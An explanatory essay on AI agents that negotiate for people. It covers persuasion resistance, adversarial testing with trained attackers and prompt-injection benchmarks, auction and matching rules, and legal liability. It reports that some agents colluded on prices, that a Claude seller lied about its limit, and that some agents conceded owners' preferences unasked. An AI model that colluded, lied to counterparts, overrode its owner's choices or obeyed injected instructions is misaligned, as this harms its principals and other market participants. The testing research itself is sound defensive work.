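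The training was unreliable. Two of the eight runs produced greedy agents, and with the same settings, all three runs on another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down into malformed text. Simply prompting a model to play tit for tat produced reciprocal behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not robust cooperation in the two splitting games.

Training an agent only for its own profit has different drawbacks. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained copies of a model to haggle with each other, the pair's combined share of the available gain fell by up to 14 percentage points. In one condition, the seller's share rose by 15 points while the buyer's fell by 22, and the difference was lost to failed deals.

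### Resisting bad arguments and accepting good ones

In an example that Piche and colleagues published, GPT-OSS-120B lost coins because it accepted the other player's false claim that scissors beat rock. Its reasoning covered arithmetic but not the possibility that the other player was lying. Training can make a model reject false claims, but it can easily make the model reject true ones too.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, were early to treat resisting and accepting persuasion as one problem. They had two small models discuss trivia questions and write several alternative replies at each turn. Each reply scored a point if it gave the right answer, plus a point for every right answer in the conversations that followed from it. They trained models to prefer the higher-scoring replies, using equal numbers of cases where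 the model should have kept its answer and where it should have changed it.

Before training, Llama 3.1 70B adopted false claims 60.8% of the time under sustained argument. Balanced training cut this to 22.7%, and training only to resist cut it to 15.1%. But training only to resist also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary trivia questions from 73% to 44%, though the results varied widely between runs. After balanced training, accuracy stayed at 73%, even when a user asked whether the model was sure. Before training, accuracy fell to 40% when a user asked this.

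In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) measured how models make both kinds of mistake, abandoning a right answer and keeping a wrong one, over three rounds of persuasion. They argued for a wrong answer if the model's first answer was right, and for the right answer if it was wrong. They compared the original Llama 3.1 8B with versions given a prompt urging caution, training only to resist persuasion, or balanced training.

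| Version | Knowledge: gave up a right answer | Knowledge: corrected a wrong answer | Safety: gave up a right answer | Safety: corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Cautious prompt | 95% | 99% | 81% | 87% |
| Trained to resist | 7% | 14% | 1% | 1% |
| Balanced training | 74% | 89% | 14% | 70% |

A model that can tell good arguments from bad ones should score low in the first column of each pair and high in the second. The model trained only to resist persuasion accepted almost no arguments, even good ones. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, where the gap between the scores for good and bad arguments reached 56 percentage points, but the gap was only 16 points on knowledge questions.

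This difference makes sense if the model judges an argument by what it already knows. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their trained model switched when it considered the new answer likely and its own unlikely. A model can often recognize the safe answer to a safety question, but Llama initially got only 37% of the knowledge questions right, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer. A seller's agent has the same difficulty when a buyer says that a competitor charges $5. It can't learn from training whether that is true, so it needs a way to look up the price. This training also wouldn't help much when a seller presents true facts selectively, because an agent then has to be skeptical about what the seller left out.

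Some newer models may already be harder to persuade. *Inter-Agent Influence* (November 2026) tested several models against each other. In two settings, Gemini 3.1 strongly influenced Gemma 4 31B, a smaller open-weight model, with estimated effects of 0.67 and 0.48. In a third setting, the estimated effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini was exactly zero in every pairing that had an estimate, including when Claude Opus 4.6 was the persuader. But Gemini 3.1's effect on Gemma in that setting was −0.30, the opposite of the direction the persuader intended. The zeros may therefore come from the setting, and they don't establish that the two models would resist persuasion elsewhere.

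An owner might be able to detect persuasion as it happens by monitoring the agent's confidence. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence gradually fell before they changed their minds. But asking models to state their confidence also made them easier to persuade. Tan and colleagues instead measured confidence by the probability the model gave to its answer, which an owner can do only if the model's provider makes those probabilities available.

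*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) found that reinforcement learning made models more accurate, but often made their accuracy drop more when other agents joined the conversation. Training that included other agents raised accuracy without making this drop larger. So an agent that will negotiate with strangers should probably train with other agents, not only on questions it answers alone.

Learning to persuade does not necessarily teach a model to resist persuasion. *AREG* (2026) warns that if the two skills are only weakly related, training one could leave the other weak. In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, Qwen2.5 was the second-best attacker of five models and also the easiest target.

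### Testing against opponents that adapt

Passing a test against known attacks is weak evidence that these defenses work. The result depends heavily on which attacks the test includes, as *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) shows. The benchmark measured how often 17 open-weight models succeeded in a negotiation while staying faithful to their user, first with a cooperative counterpart and then with six kinds of difficult one. The table gives the average change, in percentage points.

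| Counterpart's tactic | Breaches | Faithful successes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | +16 | −12 |
| Refusing to move | +3 | −9 |
| Very low offers | +6 | −7 |
| Trying to extract information | +4 | −3 |
| Urgency | +1 | 0 |
| Claims of authority | 0 | +1 |

These agents would have looked safe if the list had contained only urgency and authority. Refusing to change position did nearly as much damage as prompt injection, although it involves no trick that a filter could detect.

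Even a long and varied list of test attacks can miss rare failures. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2% of the coffee-bean negotiations, and an agent with that failure rate would have about a one-in-seven chance of getting through 1,000 such attacks without failing. A real attacker can also repeat whatever works, so the average failure rate over the list understates the danger.

Lists also go out of date once developers train against them. Huang and colleagues argue that rules based on human intuition handle the attacks their writers can imagine and miss the rest. They recommend generating new attacks from outside material, as they did with Wikipedia. For a fair test, an owner should set aside some of the source articles and use attacks based on them only for testing.

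Their article ended by promising a release about whether agents can resist these attacks. SocialReasoning-Bench, which Microsoft Research published the same month, is probably that follow-up. It measures resistance but does not provide a defense. It gives each agent two scores. Outcome optimality is how much value the agent got for its user, and due diligence is how its process compares with that of a competent decision-maker. An agent can get a good price through luck, or act carefully and still get a bad one, so an owner needs both scores to know what to fix.

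A stronger test uses an attacker that learns. *GPT-Red* (2026) trains an attacking agent and a defending agent against each other, so the attacker has to find new methods as the defender improves. The attacks serve as both training material and a test. A defender trained and tested against the same attacker could learn to resist only that attacker, so it matters that *GPT-Red* also includes human attackers with different goals and environments. The attacking agent also succeeded against target models it had not trained on. *GPT-Red* still describes robustness as "far from solved".

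For bargaining, the closest equivalent is to freeze the agent and train an opponent to earn as much as possible from it, as Piche and colleagues did. This directly estimates how exploitable the agent is, and it can find weaknesses that nobody thought to list. It is also affordable. Each run against GPT-OSS-120B took about 56 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor, and the run against GPT-5 nano took about as long and cost another $300 in usage fees.

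However, a failed attack may only mean that the attacker needed more training. The opponent began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after about 50 training steps but needed about 150 against GPT-5 nano. A tester who stopped after 100 steps would have concluded that GPT-5 nano was safe.

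## Market rules that limit what modeling can gain

An owner can protect only its own agent, but a market's operator can choose rules that make predicting other agents less profitable. Suppose two agents each submit one sealed bid for a good. One values it at $8 and knows that its rival will bid $6. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the informed agent bids just over $6 and gains almost $2. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the agent can bid $8, pay $6 and gain $2 without knowing anything about its rival.

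The average value of this knowledge depends on what the agent would do without it. Suppose the rival's bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In a first-price auction, an agent that knows only this should bid $4, which wins 40% of the time and earns the agent $4 when it wins.

| Auction | Average gain, rival's bid unknown | Average gain, rival's bid known |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | $1.60 | $3.20 |
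| Second-price | $3.20 | $3.20 |

Knowing the rival's bid doubles the agent's gain in the first-price auction and adds nothing in the second-price one. (Real rivals bid less when they have to pay their own bids, so the table doesn't show that second-price auctions are better for bidders.)

In the second-price auction, the agent's best bid is the $8 the good is worth to it, whatever the rival does. Bidding $9 would change the result only if the rival bid between $8 and $9, and the agent would then pay more than $8. If it bid $7, the result would change only if the rival bid between $7 and $8, and the agent would miss a profitable purchase.

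### What strategy-proof rules leave open

A market rule is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by misreporting what it wants than by telling the truth, whatever the others report. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) explains that without this property, participants who understand the system gain at the expense of honest or uninformed ones.

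Even when an auction is strategy-proof for bidders, the seller can still use what it knows. A seller that expects bids of $8 and $6 can enter a false bid of $7.99 under another name, so the winner pays $7.99 instead of $6. The winner was still right to bid $8. A seller could get the same result openly by setting a minimum price of $7.99.

It doesn't stop collusion either, because the definition considers only one agent misreporting at a time. If the rival agrees to bid nothing, the winner pays nothing, and the two can share the $6 they saved. Language model agents may collude readily. Anthropic had groups of three to eight agents compete on price, all with the same costs and instructions to maximize their own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round three. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they used a public listings board to match each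 other's prices to the penny.

Most of the experiments on concessions involved one buyer and one seller, and good rules are harder to find for that case. In the grocery negotiations by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the seller's limit for rice was never above $2.10 and the buyer's was never below it. If the market had fixed the price at $2.10, every pair could have traded, the two sides would have gained equally on average, and knowing the other side's limit would have been worthless. A fixed price works this well only because the two ranges don't overlap. If both limits could fall anywhere from $1.20 to $3.00, a fixed price of $2.10 would miss half the worthwhile trades and a quarter of the possible gain. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when the ranges overlap, no rule can secure every worthwhile trade unless somebody subsidizes the trading or forces the agents to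 take part.

### Do agents tell the truth when it pays?

Hoshino and colleagues tested strategy-proof rules in markets without prices, such as one that matches five job seekers with five companies. Every agent already knew everyone's preferences, which a steering agent would otherwise have to learn.

Suppose a job seeker prefers company X to company Y. X prefers a rival who will also apply there, and Y prefers the job seeker to its only other applicant, whose first choice is Y. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston once used to assign school places, every acceptance is final. If the job seeker honestly lists X first, the rival gets X, and Y fills before the job seeker can be considered there. A job seeker who foresees this can list Y first and get it. Under deferred acceptance, a company can drop an applicant it has provisionally accepted when a better one applies. The job seeker can list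 X first, be rejected, and still displace the applicant Y was holding, so knowing the rival's plans helps only under the Boston mechanism.

The agents ran on late-2025 versions of GPT-5.2, with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent submitted a ranking of the companies, and the researchers counted how often the ranking matched the agent's true preferences. They ran 100 trials for every combination of model, mechanism, set of preferences and type of market.

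| Mechanism | Strategy-proof for job seekers? | Truthful agents | Truthful people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship: job seekers choose in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | about 55% |
| Top trading cycles: job seekers trade places where they have priority | Yes | mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance: reruns the process without applications that only blocked others | Only in a weaker sense | 87% | about 70% |
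| Boston | No | much lower | low |

In the tests of the two versions of deferred acceptance, agents and people had the same sets of preferences and nearly the same instructions. The other human figures come from experiments with different instructions, so they are only a rough guide.

Agents were more truthful than people under deferred acceptance, where many people misreport their preferences even though they can't gain by it. This may be partly because the models' training data described the mechanism. Some agents named it or its best strategy in their reasoning, although the prompts mentioned neither, so a newly invented rule might not work as well. Wording also mattered, since GPT-5.2 misreported more often when the researchers described the same problem as a job market than when they described it as school admissions.

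Under the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported their preferences often got a better match than if everyone had told the truth. They could evidently use what they knew about the others, though this comparison doesn't isolate what each agent gained from its own misreport. Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, misreporting often backfired.

The rules also produced stable matches more often than negotiation in randomly assigned pairs did. A match is stable if no job seeker and company would both rather have each other than the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced stable matches in at least 86% of trials in every setting, while negotiation in random pairs did so in at most 60%. But negotiation did well in three settings when job seekers could choose whom to talk to, producing stable matches in 99% or 100% of trials.

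This protects only the job seekers. Hoshino and colleagues cite a proof by Alvin Roth that no mechanism can be both stable and strategy-proof for everyone. A company that knows the job seekers' preferences may still gain by misreporting its own, but the companies in these tests had no opportunity to misreport.

### Identity and probing

A rule that makes truthful bidding the best strategy in one sale can put an agent at a disadvantage in the next. An agent that truthfully bids $8 reveals the most it would pay. If the seller sees that bid and recognizes the agent a week later, the seller can set a minimum price of $7.99. The market's operator therefore has to decide who can see past bids and whether anyone can link them to a particular agent.

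Past games help a steering agent predict how others will act. The predictor that Shapira and colleagues built became much more accurate in bargaining after 16 of them. Suppose a seller refuses to deal with any account that has walked away from three negotiations. A buyer that wants to watch 16 negotiations then needs six accounts. If accounts are free, the rule does little to stop the buyer. If each costs $5, the buyer spends $30. If knowing how the seller concedes saves the buyer $3 per purchase, it breaks even after ten purchases. At $50 per account, it would need 100 purchases, but a $50 fee would also keep out honest buyers that want to buy only one item.

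Anthropic notes that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and can be copied or repurposed at will. An agent with a new name may therefore have already probed the same seller many times. An owner may also have changed an agent's model or prompt since the last deal, so an agent that keeps its name may not behave as it did before.

Stable identities would help a target notice that the same buyer keeps asking for prices and leaving. They would also let a steering agent collect the target's own dealings under one name. If the market publishes a log of every offer, the steering agent doesn't need to probe. A reasonable compromise is for the operator to verify who owns each account and publish whether its agent keeps its agreements, but keep the agent's offers private. The operator would still have all the offers, so agents would have to trust it not to use or sell them. Hiding one agent's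 offers also does little good if a near-copy with the same model and scaffold trades somewhere with public records.

A steering agent that wants repeat business may hold back if other agents can recognize it. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) cites two field experiments with human customers. Dubé and Misra estimated that personalized prices raised a company's expected profit by 19% over its best uniform price. Both figures are for the same company, so the difference is a fair measure of what modeling the customers was worth. Customers' total gain fell by 23%, although more than 60% of them got a lower price. Anderson and Simester studied customers who had recently paid more for an item that the company then discounted. Those who saw deeper discounts placed 14.8% fewer orders over the next 28 months.

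An agent won't resent a high price in this way unless its owner designs it to. In Xie's theoretical model, a buyer's agent keeps a reference price, and offers above it damage the relationship if the agent can trace them to the seller. This gives the seller a reason to keep its offers lower, but only if it expects to meet the same buyer again and the buyer can recognize the seller.

### Rules for agents that represent people

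A company can also restrict what its own agents do to others. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses to train its models, says Claude should be honest and considerate toward the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. Claude should be courteous to other people's agents as long as they are courteous too. It doesn't have to follow their instructions, and it may treat them with suspicion if they become adversarial. It should treat instructions in outside documents or messages as information rather than commands, which is the right response to prompt injection.

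Anthropic adopted these rules in January 2026, but they are training aims that no code enforces. *Claude's Constitution* acknowledges in its introduction that Claude might not always live up to them. The Claude Opus 4.7 seller that lied about its limit in the grocery negotiations is one example. Honesty also doesn't rule out steering, since a buyer can wait for a lower price without saying anything false.

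More detailed rules may follow. In October 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic was asking law firms how lawyers pursue a client's interests while reaching fair outcomes. According to 凤凰网's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), a Chinese account of that article, the company was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, including how often an agent should check with its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. It had also explored having users sign a document setting out the agent's task and rules. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, gives a similar account in Swedish. The information came from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment, so these are ideas under study, not adopted rules.

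Fairness to the other side can conflict with loyalty to the user. According to 凤凰网, agents told to be tough did slightly better than others in Anthropic's book-trading experiment. Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would get one. An owner might approve of that, but should probably get to decide whether the agent makes that concession.

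Some laws already apply to deals between agents. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. An owner whose agent sells coffee beans at a loss therefore can't cancel the sale merely because nobody reviewed it. The act also lets a person undo a mistake made while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, if that agent offered no way to prevent or correct it. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals*, a legal framework for testing agents, treats this provision as a minimum that contracts can't waive. The provision covers a person's mistake, but it is less clear whether it covers a mistake by that person's own agent.

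Owners may also be held responsible for what their agents say. *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026) describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada's support chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying a full-price ticket. The airline argued that it wasn't responsible for the chatbot's statement, but a tribunal made it pay. The customer was a person, so the case didn't settle what happens when one agent misleads another.

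Compensation may not deter false statements that are rarely discovered. Suppose a seller's agent gains $3 by inventing a shortage, and buyers discover one such lie in ten. If the owner only has to return the $3 when a lie is discovered, lying still earns an average of $2.70. Lying loses money on average only if the owner also pays a penalty of more than $27 for each discovered lie.

Existing law already addresses some questions of contract and liability for agents that trade on people's behalf, but neither the electronic transactions act nor the Air Canada ruling limits what an agent may infer about another agent's policy, or how it may use what it infers. Anthropic therefore overstated the gap in contract and liability law when it wrote in April 2026, after its Project Deal experiment, that the policy and legal frameworks for such agents did not yet exist. *Anthropic’s AI agent-to-agent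 marketplace experiment* took up Anthropic's point in the legal trade press.

Other proposals rely more on software. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Riedl, 2025) uses the law of human agents to identify what could go wrong, then looks for technical solutions. It argues that the usual division of software between a user's program and a company's server already addresses several of these problems, arguably better than the law disciplines human agents. For example, a shop's server could refuse any order the buyer has not confirmed.

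Xie considers requiring agents to prove how they reached a price. Suppose a good costs the seller $4, and both owners tell their agents to split the gain equally. The seller's agent estimates that the good is worth $9 to the buyer, so it asks for $6.50. The buyer's agent estimates $7, so it won't pay more than $5.50, and there is no deal. Proof that the seller's agent followed the equal-split rule wouldn't help, because the two agents disagree about what the good is worth to the buyer. Evidence for the $9 estimate might persuade the buyer's agent to pay more. Proof of following the rule would help if the buyer's agent instead suspected the seller's agent of ignoring it and charging as much as it could.
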